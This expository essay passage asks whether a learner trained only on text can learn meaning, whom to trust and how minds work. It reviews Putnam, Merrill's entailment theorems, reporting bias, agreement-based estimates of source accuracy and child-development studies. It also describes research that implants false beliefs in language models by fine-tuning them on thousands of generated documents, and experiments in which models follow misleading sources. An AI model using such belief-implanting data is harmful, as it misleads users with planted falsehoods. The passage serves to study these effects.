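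One objection is that nobody would mean anything as contorted as "has a partner that barks". Lewis made a similar reply to Putnam in 1984, arguing that words refer to natural classes of things when they can. A learner could have a built-in preference for such classes, but would have to apply it to the things themselves. From text alone, it could learn at most that "barks" is a simpler expression than "has a partner that barks", which is true on either interpretation.

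Matching words to pictures can succeed despite Putnam's argument because the method fixes one relation in advance, by assuming that similar words go with similar pictures. If "chases" has to keep its ordinary meaning, Rex and Tib can't be swapped either, because the cat doesn't chase the dog. Once a few relations are fixed on both sides, only swaps that preserve all of them remain, like the swap of two equally common letters in Shannon's two-letter language. The world is asymmetric enough that there may be few such swaps. But a learner needs some access to the world to fix even one relation.

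If Brandom is right about meaning, the two interpretations of "Rex" don't differ in meaning, since exactly the same inferences hold on both. That is hard to accept when "Rex" refers to a dog on one and a cat on the other. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "Rex" refers to the dog because of the word's history, whether or not the learner could ever find this out.

### What assertions can teach

Three papers by William Merrill and various colleagues use theorems and measurements instead of the octopus thought experiment. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked what a learner could get from assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. They gave the learner a generous advantage by letting it choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there,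 and always get the right answer.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+2" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed with a simple procedure. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string that equals it. "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all get the same number. The learner then knows which expressions are equal, but the number it uses for 4 is arbitrary, so it has recovered meaning only up to the kind of swap that Putnam described.

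Next, suppose an expression's value can depend on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. In each context, a program checks whether some number n is smaller than M. The learner can ask whether the result is "true" when n is 5, or 500, or a million. If the answer is always yes, M may be infinite, or just one more than the largest number tried. The learner can't tell which with any finite set of questions, and so can't work out in general when the program's result equals "true".

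Merrill and colleagues present this as a limit on learners that have no access to the world, and say it proves nothing about natural languages. But someone who ran the program and watched its output would face the same uncertainty after any finite number of runs, so the limit isn't special to text. They also point out that if n has a known upper limit, a learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem is therefore weaker support for the octopus argument than it first appears, because it requires the learner to have perfect knowledge of infinitely many cases.

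### Reading entailment from an ideal model

A sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) that a learner could work out which sentences entail which from how often they occur together. The proof assumes that writers follow Grice's norms of being truthful and informative without wasting words.

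Suppose someone has written "I have two cats." They can add "I have a cat", which the first sentence entails, add "One is orange", which it doesn't, or stop. Suppose also that half of all such writers have an orange cat. One kind of writer picks at random between stopping and adding any of the sentences that are true. Another kind tries to be informative, and gives a weight of 1 to stopping, 1/2 to a redundant sentence because it takes effort, and 4 to a true sentence that adds information.

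| After "I have two cats." | Writer who picks any true sentence | Informative writer |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat." | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| "One is orange." | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Stops | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The entailed sentence is the more common of the two for one writer and the rarer for the other. A learner that looked only at which sentence was more common would need to know what kind of writer it was reading. The proof avoids this with a clever comparison. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by y, and p(x$) for the probability that it consists of x and then stops. Then x entails y if and only if

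p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right-hand side measures how often writers repeat themselves word for word. In the example, the informative writer is half as likely to add "I have a cat" as to stop, whether the previous sentence was "I have a cat" or "I have two cats". The writer who picks any true sentence is equally likely to add it or stop in both cases. We can therefore apply the test without knowing how much a writer dislikes redundancy, but it assumes that a writer dislikes an entailed sentence exactly as much as a verbatim repetition. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports in an erratum that some rare pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also pass the test.

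Counting how often sentences occur requires too much text to be practical. The 2022 paper estimates that a learner using raw frequencies would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences for entailment, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. The larger figure is about ten million times the training text of GPT-3, a large model from 2020. A model that generalises from shorter patterns needs less text. In an artificial language with seven utterances, a model that used three utterances at a time separated entailed pairs from others better than counting did.

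The paper also proves, more generally, that for any account of how writers choose their words, a text pattern corresponding to entailment exists as long as differences in meaning make some difference to what they write. The proof takes the account of the writers as given, so it doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller. If a learner has to find out both what the sentences mean and how writers choose them, two different pairs of answers may fit exactly the same text, as with the biscuit reports that fitted two kinds of speaker. The proof also doesn't identify the pattern or show whether any computer could detect it.

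### When the prediction ran backwards

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, with pairs of sentences that people had labelled. The scores distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and better models generally did so more clearly. But on the broad collections of sentences, entailed sentences had higher scores than the rest, when according to the theory they should have had lower ones. The predicted direction held only in some special cases, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or".

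To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences that the preceding five already entailed. Between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences qualified, depending on the source. They roughly estimate that if writers always avoided redundancy, about one sentence in 100,000 would qualify. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, such as a remark, after a list of complaints, that the oysters were disappointing.

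Merrill and colleagues first assumed that writers repeat themselves in case readers miss something, but this didn't explain the reversal. A better candidate is that writers are more willing to state a conclusion when a good explanation has made it easier to take in. Someone who has described watery, tasteless oysters may well conclude that they were disappointing, but would hardly write "The oysters were disappointing. The oysters were disappointing." Summaries therefore break the assumption that writers treat an entailed sentence like a verbatim repetition. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't predict the difference between "and" and "or". Errors in the models' probabilities could also have contributed to the reversal.

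The models had evidently learned something about entailment from text. But Merrill and colleagues could tell that the relation was the reverse of what the 2022 theory predicted only because they had sentences that people had already labelled. A text-only learner that applied the theory to its own probabilities would have got many of its conclusions backwards, and the scores alone would not have revealed the error. To correct it, the learner would have had to discover from the text that people summarise, which requires recognising a summary.

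### What people leave out

The same norms that make redundancy rare also make text a distorted record of the world. People seldom write that a dog has four legs, because readers already know it, but they do mention when a dog has three. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this *reporting bias* in 2013. In the large collection of text they examined, "murdered" was far more common than "exhaled".

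Suppose writers meet 1,000 sheep, of which 950 are white and 50 black. They mention the colour of 2 per cent of the white ones and 60 per cent of the black ones. The text therefore contains 19 mentions of white sheep and 30 of black sheep, and a learner that assumed these counts matched the proportions of actual sheep would conclude that about 61 per cent of sheep are black. For each colour, the text determines only the number of sheep multiplied by the rate at which writers mention their colour, just as Karla's preferences determined only the product of probability and utility.

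Other sentences can help a learner correct its counts. A children's book may say that most sheep are white, and the idiom "the black sheep of the family" makes little sense if most sheep are black. But to understand these sentences well enough to use them, the learner must already distinguish statements about sheep in general from remarks about a particular sheep, which is the kind of interpretation it was trying to learn.

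The bias affects knowledge of people at least as much. Novelists rarely write that a character believed the floor would hold her, though almost everyone who crosses a room believes this. They write about beliefs when those beliefs are mistaken, secret or in dispute. A learner that estimated how often people are wrong from how often writers use the word "believed" would overestimate human error.

### Predicting the next word

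Premise 4 of the circle was that a learner must already be able to interpret text to learn about people from it. Next-word prediction is the best reason to doubt this. A learner that reads "The bridge is" and guesses "closed" can check its guess against the next word. It doesn't have to know what a bridge is, whether the writer was sincere, or even that there was a writer. The text provides both the prompt and the correct answer, as the French sentence does in back-translation.

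The learner can start by reducing its penalty through simple regularities, such as that "the" is common and that *u* follows *q*. Later it can reduce the penalty further only by finding subtler regularities, some of which depend on what sentences mean. In Merrill and colleagues' 2024 experiment, scores for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) rose during one model's training, with a sharp increase at around a billion tokens. The training included no entailment labels and no reward for judging entailment correctly. Learning from text can therefore produce interpretation, or something that performs part of its function, without requiring it beforehand.

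The procedure also avoids Roxanne's mistake with the petrol gauge, because its predictions can be wrong. If a learner predicts "closed" and the next word is "open", the prediction counts as an error whatever the learner assumed.

Bender and Koller could accept all this, since the octopus in their thought experiment is an excellent predictor, but they would deny that predicting forms amounts to learning meanings. Premise 4 is only about whether the learner can begin, which it can do without meanings. Their remaining objection is that the learner may never get from patterns in the text to anything outside it.

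That remaining objection is serious. Prediction removes the psychological obstacle in the circle but not the evidential one, because the penalty depends only on the words. Two interpretations that give every text the same probability get the same penalty, however much the learner reads. In one, Rex might be a dog and in the other a cat, or a diary might be honest in one and a perfectly consistent fiction in the other. Good predictions also don't show that the text is true, since a learner trained on one confident liar's writing would get very good at predicting lies.

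Predicting the next word may also be a slow way to learn about the world. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that a small text model, trained to predict representations instead of words, matched image models more closely than next-word predictors 660 times its size did. Next-word predictors must also learn spelling, style and choice of synonym, because all of these affect the next word. Experiments are needed to determine whether they also learn how people think.

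## Working out which writers to trust without an answer key

A learner that has read only one consistent liar can't find out that he lies, because nothing it reads contradicts him. But a library holds work by many writers on the same subjects, and when two of them disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong. A statistician can use a long record of these agreements and disagreements to estimate how accurate each writer is, without learning who was right in any particular case.

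### Three diaries

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo lived near the same bridge, and each recorded in a diary every day whether it was open. Ada was right on 90 per cent of days, Ben on 80 and Cleo on 70. A historian who has only the diaries doesn't know these figures, but can count how often each pair agrees.

There are only two possible answers, so two diarists agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, the historian will find these rates:

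| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 74% |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 66% |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 62% |

Independence here means that a mistake by Ada doesn't change the chance that Ben makes one on the same day. The figures also depend on the assumption that each diarist is as accurate on days when the bridge was open as on days when it was closed.

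The historian sees only the last column. To work back from it, we can put each diarist's accuracy *p* on a different scale, a = 2p − 1. Someone who is always right scores 1 on this scale, someone who guesses scores 0, and someone who is always wrong scores −1. The rate at which Ada and Ben agree is then

p(Ada) × p(Ben) + (1 − p(Ada)) × (1 − p(Ben)) = (1 + a(Ada) × a(Ben)) / 2

If we double an agreement rate and subtract 1, we therefore get the product of two scores:

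- a(Ada) × a(Ben) = 0.48
- a(Ada) × a(Cleo) = 0.32
- a(Ben) × a(Cleo) = 0.24

Multiplying the two products that include Ada and dividing by the one that doesn't gives a(Ada)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Ada's score is therefore 0.8, so her accuracy is 0.9. Ben's score is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

Two diaries would not have been enough to work out how accurate each diarist was. If they agreed 74 per cent of the time, the diarists could be right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 74 per cent of the time. A single entry in the shop's account book fitted many prices in the same way.

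The historian can use the accuracies to settle disputes. Suppose Ada writes "open" and the others write "closed". If open and closed days are equally common, the chance that the bridge was open is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or 49 per cent. A majority vote would give "closed" without showing that the two answers are almost equally likely.

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979, to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in recording facts about patients. It starts with a guess at the true answers, uses that to estimate everyone's error rates, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. More recently, *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used the shortcut with three sources at a time to train computer programs on data that nobody had labelled. To find interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news, for instance, an analyst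 might combine a face detector with a search of the captions for his name. The software estimates how accurate such sources are from how often they agree, then combines their votes into labels. On standard tests it matched or beat earlier systems, and estimated the accuracies 170 times faster on average.

### The mirror image

The equation a(Ada)² = 0.64 has another solution, −0.8. It gives Ben a score of −0.6 and Cleo −0.4, so the accuracies become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On this solution the diarists were usually wrong, and the bridge was closed on most of the days when they agreed that it was open. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so more diaries would not help the historian choose between them.

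The usual way to choose is to assume that the diarists do better than chance, as Fu and colleagues require of their sources on average. This assumption is weaker than the principle of charity, because a diarist who is wrong 49 days out of 100 satisfies it. The historian needs it for only one diarist, because all three products are positive, so the scores must have the same sign. The diaries settle everything about the three people's accuracy except whether they do better or worse than chance, which Shogenji's tastings also left open.

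Knowing roughly how often the bridge was open would also show which solution is right. If it was open on 70 per cent of days, the mirror solution implies that it was open on 30 per cent. A historian who knows that the village used the bridge most of the time can reject the mirror solution without assuming anything about the diarists. But either this knowledge comes from outside the texts, or somebody wrote it down and the historian has to trust that person.

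The method can also handle sources that make one kind of mistake more often than another, such as a diarist who never misses a closure but sometimes records one that didn't happen. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that three sources are enough to recover separate error rates for each true answer. The proof assumes that the sources err independently and that the learner knows in advance how common each answer is.

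### Copying

Suppose Cleo never looked at the bridge and copied Ben's diary every evening. Ben and Cleo now agree on every day, and each agrees with Ada on 74 per cent of days. The products are 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The same calculation gives a(Ben)² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, so Ben and Cleo appear perfect. Ada, the best witness, gets the lowest score, 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 74 per cent.

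Because of this error, the historian will side with Ben and Cleo whenever Ada disagrees with them. Ada is right and Ben wrong on 18 per cent of days, and the reverse is true on 8 per cent, so the historian will be wrong in about 69 per cent of these disputes.

With a fourth diary, written by Dan, the historian can test the assumption of independence and expose the copying. If all four people judge independently, the product for Ada and Ben times the product for Cleo and Dan must equal the product for Ben and Cleo times the product for Ada and Dan. If Dan is right 60 per cent of the time and Cleo copied Ben, the first figure is about 0.06 and the second is 0.16, so the historian knows that somebody's mistakes are not independent. Fu and colleagues normally have the user specify which sources depend on each other, but note that software can also estimate this from the votes.

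Comparing diaries cannot reveal an error that all of them share, however many there are. Suppose all the diarists copied their entries from a printed timetable of bridge closures, and made independent slips in copying it. The agreement rates would be the same as in the first table, and the historian would again conclude that Ada is 90 per cent accurate, but this would be her accuracy in copying the timetable. If the timetable was right only 60 per cent of the time, Ada was right about the bridge on 58 per cent of days. Agreement measures how closely each source follows whatever the sources have in common, which may not be the truth.

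A text-only learner would meet both problems constantly, because newspapers reprint agency reports and websites copy each other. Unlike the historian, whose diaries answer one question in one word, a learner that reads ordinary prose also has to recognise that "the crossing was shut" and "nobody could get over the river" give the same answer. The method can replace an answer key, but only if the learner can already interpret what it reads.

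### Learning whom to trust during training

Training could teach a language model something like a table of which writers agree, even though nobody gives it one, because text from an accurate source should help it predict other text. For example, an encyclopedia entry on a city makes later sentences about that city easier to predict than a hoax about it does.

*Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with invented chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned models on news reports about the chatbots, in which two outlets contradicted each other. The training data also included examples that named no outlet but matched what the more reliable one reported. In every version of the experiment, the models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer.

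In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked the harder question of whether a model that has learned that a source is useful then learns *more* from new statements by that source. They used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter base model, which is small by present standards. Their data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as where the person was born. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so "What did Cleopatra do?" might become "What did xyz do?"

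Some training texts defined the aliases. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "*tag* xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model could not have encountered them before. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the data. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer about xyz's occupation was "Queen". Definitions with another tag never matched, so abc might be defined as Socrates even though the answers about abc were false of Socrates. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to connect them across its training data.

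The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions, answers and definitions with both tags.
2. They trained it further on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but without any questions. All the new definitions were correct.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better about those whose definitions had the useful tag, so it had "internalised" these definitions more, their term for treating a text's content as true when answering related questions. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases.

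The second stage of training did not reward this difference. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, and the only difference was how much it later used each kind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, though no one had designed it to do so.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers. When one tag was right for 95 per cent of aliases and the other for 5 per cent, the model relied more on a definition's tag than on its fit. It learned the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few correct ones, even though the training data contained answers that could have corrected it.

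### What causes the effect

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that best reduces the penalty on the current text. In one of the two explanations Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider, the direction for a definition is close to the direction for the matching questions, so learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the two directions were already more alike for definitions with the useful tag than for those with the other tag. The researchers couldn't say why. They suspected a known side effect of training on small batches of text, and larger batches did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else, which makes this result hard to interpret.

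The other explanation is that the model stores definitions in different places according to their tags, and learns to retrieve them more often from the useful place. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered a question, to identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. The classifier failed for the standard word order. The model therefore probably discounts bad sources during training, rather than recalling the source and discounting it when answering. It seems to keep what it learned without a record of where it came from.

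One could describe what the model learned as abduction, or inference to the best explanation, since a source's reliability would explain why its definitions fit the answers. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can use facts from their training data to explain what they observe. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replied in German. When GPT-4o saw a conversation full of German replies, it could identify the chatbot as Pangolin. It mostly failed with a chatbot that used words beginning with vowels, and with one that always gave the wrong yes-or-no answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, that their model learned to read the tags as "this is true" and "this is false", but they admit that this interpretation would not have led them to predict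 the result.

Their experiment has other weaknesses. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the useful tag, and they don't know why. The effect largely depended on the name coming last in the definition. They used only artificial data, and say someone still has to reproduce the effect with the kind of text real models learn from. But they also found the effect in several other language models and in a network that classified pictures of digits, and it grew with the size of the model.

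The experiment partly resolves the circularity, because the tags meant nothing to the model at the start and it learned to trust one of them without first assuming that either was honest. But it had something like an answer key, since the questions came with answers and Pythia had already learned in pretraining that Cleopatra was a queen. A model trained from scratch on a version with numbers in place of people showed a weak form of the effect, so prior knowledge isn't essential, but the answers still were. "Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make the wrong sources look consistent, which is the same problem as the shared timetable.

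### Forty thousand documents from one source

Real documents don't have tags, but they differ in style and in whom they cite. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on invented biographies that gave conflicting details about the same name in different styles, and found that the models favoured the formal versions. Style is some guide to accuracy, but unreliable writers can also write formally.

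In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found much less sensitivity to credibility. They taught false facts to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, by training it on 40,000 documents that another model had written. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the right figure is about 350 °F. The training worked well. The model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and usually defended its new beliefs when another model argued against them.

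To find out whether apparent credibility mattered, they rewrote the documents in several ways:

- with well-known, credible people and institutions in place of the invented ones
- with believable but fictional people and institutions
- without any names, affiliations or other signs of authority
- in layman's language in place of technical terms

Changing the people and institutions made no difference to what the model believed. Layman's language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and didn't contradict one another.

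This result is compatible with that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because source information was more useful in their experiment. There, the tag was the only clue to whether a new definition was right, and the model had just been trained on examples where using the tag helped. Llama had no such training, and its 40,000 new documents never disagreed about the cakes, so distinguishing between their sources would have helped little.

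But Slocum and colleagues had generated all 40,000 documents from one description of a world in which the false fact was true. A reader who knew this would give them about as much weight as a single document. The model appears to have made the mistake that the historian makes with Ben and Cleo. When the researchers used many different prompts to generate the same number of documents, the false belief spread further into the model's reasoning about related subjects. Varied documents look more like independent reports than paraphrases do.

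Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were easier to dislodge from the model, and they left different traces inside it than true beliefs did. A model has read a great deal about gravity that contradicts the inverse cube claim, but little that would contradict a false claim about an obscure subject.

### Weighing sources in a prompt

A model can also find a source in a prompt, the text a user gives it to respond to. This is a different task from learning about sources in training, because the model can reason about the claim and its source together before it answers, and its parameters don't change. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt beside the questions, the model used them, but there was no implicit meta-learning, since nothing changed how it would learn later. Being good at one of these tasks doesn't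 guarantee that a model is good at the other.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested what they call media literacy. They had a model write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. In one example, the encyclopedia gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story has read that it is $9.5 billion.

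The models did fairly well when a good source contradicted a bad one. They did badly when the only relevant source was untrustworthy, even though the prompt told them to ignore such sources and say "I don't know". Every model gave the bad source's answer more than 35 per cent of the time, and most almost always did. Yet all of them could say which sources were better when asked. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did better, apparently because they wrote down a judgement of the source and could then use it. The error rates are out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier, but later work has also found a gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement.

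Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of equally plausible claims about invented people and things, then measured how attributing the claims to invented sources changed the models' answers. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. When asked directly which source was more credible, they mostly showed the same preference more strongly, but they reversed it in 38 of 195 comparisons.

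These preferences must come from training, since the sources were fictional and the prompts gave no evidence about them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both text and images also associate eight real news outlets with different levels of credibility, and that these levels correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Those ratings are disputed, so the correlation shows that the models have learned the outlets' reputations, which may or may not be deserved.

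Schuster and colleagues could reverse the models' preference for a more credible source by repeating the less credible source's claim. Repetition adds no evidence, but the models responded as if it did. Further training reduced this bias by up to 79 per cent while keeping most of the original preferences, which suggests that the bias is not a fixed limit of the models.

Such experiments are hard to score because a model that changes its answer when a better source contradicts it may be weighing sources well, or may just be agreeing with whatever it read last. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists which authority to follow in a conflict as the field's first unresolved question. It recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively the claim is written, and counting both incorrect and correct switches.

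### Sources that are no better than chance

If a prompt states exactly how reliable a source is, we can calculate how much the model should change its probabilities. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) did this with four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt described a predictor that was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, then gave the predictor's answer.

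The predictor names an option with probability r if that option is correct and (1 − r) / 3 if it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the prediction should therefore multiply the odds of the named option by 3r / (1 − r). At r = 0.25 this factor is 1, so the prediction carries no information. Below 0.25 the prediction counts against the option, and at r = 0 it rules the option out.

Guo and colleagues chose options to which the models, when given no hint, had assigned probabilities spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. The "ideal" column below assumes an exactly even spread.

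| Declared accuracy | Ideal | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | 22% | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| 75% | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

The percentages are how often the model chose the predicted option. Gemma followed an always-wrong predictor nearly as often as an always-right one. Qwen used the stated accuracy more, but still moved strongly towards predictions it should have ignored or rejected.

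Source labels produced similar results. "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" multiplied the odds of C by an average of about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma. A professor had a larger effect, so the models distinguished between sources. Even attributing the answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" slightly raised the odds. A warning not to rely on the source reduced its influence but didn't remove it.

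The models did understand negation, since they moved away from C when a professor thought that the answer was *not* C. They had trouble inferring from a source's record that its word should count against a claim. Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for following hints. A small artificial model learned to follow both an informative source and a worthless one when it was rewarded equally for following each. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this happened in Gemma or Qwen. In some of the written reasoning, the models took the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction, so part of the error may come from misreading the sentence's purpose.

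All these models had between two and four billion parameters, because the experiment needed hundreds of answers to every question. Much larger models may do better.

### How much a report is worth, and about what

Trust also affects how easily later evidence changes a belief. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give heads a probability of one half, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the "weight" of earlier information in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model information about a coin in different forms, then showed it new tosses and calculated how many tosses the earlier information had counted for.

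A list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence reporting their totals should each count as 64 tosses. Depending on the model, the list counted as between 20 and 53 tosses, and the sentence as between 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer to 64. The models were even less consistent with testimony. When a source stated the coin's probability of heads, the statement could count as 54 tosses under one question and outweigh any number of tosses under another with the same correct answer. When the models first wrote out the counts, however, the list and the sentence each counted as between 58 and 67 tosses. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the evidence by rereading the text.

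Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models about an invented village where Oren and Teo forecast every week whether the river would be high or low. The prompt listed 20 weeks of forecasts and results, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. The models gave a man's new forecast a probability 15 to 41 percentage points higher when he had the better record. A reader with no other information should estimate a difference of about 36 points, so some models came close.

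Both men then gave opinions on questions nobody could check, such as whether a summer fever came from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. In five models, the better forecaster's support for a natural cause counted for 18 to 30 points more than the other man's. For spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. Llama 3.3 recalled the forecasting record and used it for new forecasts, but hardly applied it even to natural causes.

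A probability that starts near zero is hard to raise, so Guan repeated the test with the model playing a villager in a world where people believed in spirits. Four of the five models still gave the forecaster more credit for claims about goats than for claims about ghosts. The difference disappeared in Qwen, so its earlier result probably had more to do with the low probability it assigned to spirits. The test used only eight pairs of claims, and most models answered each prompt once.

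Jennifer Lackey raised the same issue about people when she objected that checking reports of beer in the fridge gives us little evidence about whether reports of ancient Greece are reliable. Someone can be right about the river because he reads a marked post in the water, which is little evidence of what he knows about fevers. The models partly accounted for this. Every model trusted the better forecaster less about natural causes if he said that a river spirit gave him his forecasts, even though his record was just as good.

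## Whether exposure to language can teach a theory of mind

To judge whether a man who forecasts a river well is likely to understand fevers, a reader needs some idea of how people come to know things. Most children have some idea of this before they can read, and psychologists disagree about how much of it comes from language. If language teaches children how minds work, a text-only learner might be able to learn it that way too.

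The usual measure of theory of mind is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The experimenter asks a child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. A child who understands that Maxi missed the move says the blue cupboard, and a child who goes by their own knowledge says the green one. Maxi's belief has to be false, because if the chocolate had stayed where it was, a child who ignored what Maxi believed would still answer correctly.

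Children generally pass spoken versions of the false-belief test at about four, according to *False belief understanding in deaf children*. To pass, a child must follow the story, remember it and understand the question, so a child who fails may still have a theory of mind. Passing is also limited evidence, because the test covers only beliefs, mostly about where something is.

### What infants know before they talk

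In the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin let infants of about 18 months look at one toy while an adult looked at another in a bucket and said a new word. When the adult later asked for the toy by that name, the infants tended to choose the one from the bucket. They had connected the word with what the adult was looking at. If they had linked it to the toy they were looking at themselves, they would have learned the wrong meaning.

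Baldwin's infants used the same kind of evidence as Davidson's interpreter, and text doesn't contain it. They also needed some sense of what another person was attending to, which is a simpler kind of mind-reading than attributing a false belief.

This early attention to people may be the beginning of a fuller theory of mind. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* describes 45 infants whose attention to intentional actions at 10 to 12 months predicted how well they did on false-belief tests at four years. Earlier researchers had found the same link in groups of 17 to 20 children. In a group of 15, attention to tones did not predict later theory of mind, so general alertness probably doesn't fully explain the link. All these groups were small.

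Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs long before they can pass Maxi's test. Their evidence comes from experiments without words, which measure where infants look and for how long. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to reach. Similar experiments suggested that infants can attribute false beliefs as early as six months. If these results are right, language lets children show an understanding they already have.

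But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the 2007 result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it twice, with 48 and then 78 young children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tried again with 160 children and help from two of the original researchers. Only about half the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. The test therefore failed to measure what children expect people to do, and it gives little evidence about whether they understand beliefs.

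A much larger project tested the simpler question of whether toddlers distinguish a person who knows something from one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) found the distinction in the eye movements of 703 adults but not in those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The project belongs to ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of the consortium's first ten years, points out that a long look can mean surprise, interest or confusion, and that testing more babies doesn't show which.

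Some evidence from other methods is more favourable. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers judged characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location had kept a character from helping. It is therefore unclear whether children understand false beliefs before they have much language. There is better evidence that children notice what other people are looking at and trying to do, and use this to learn their first words.

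### Children who learn a language late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of them meet nobody who signs fluently until they go to school. They can see people acting and reacting all day, so their development shows how much of a theory of mind a child can acquire through perception with little language.

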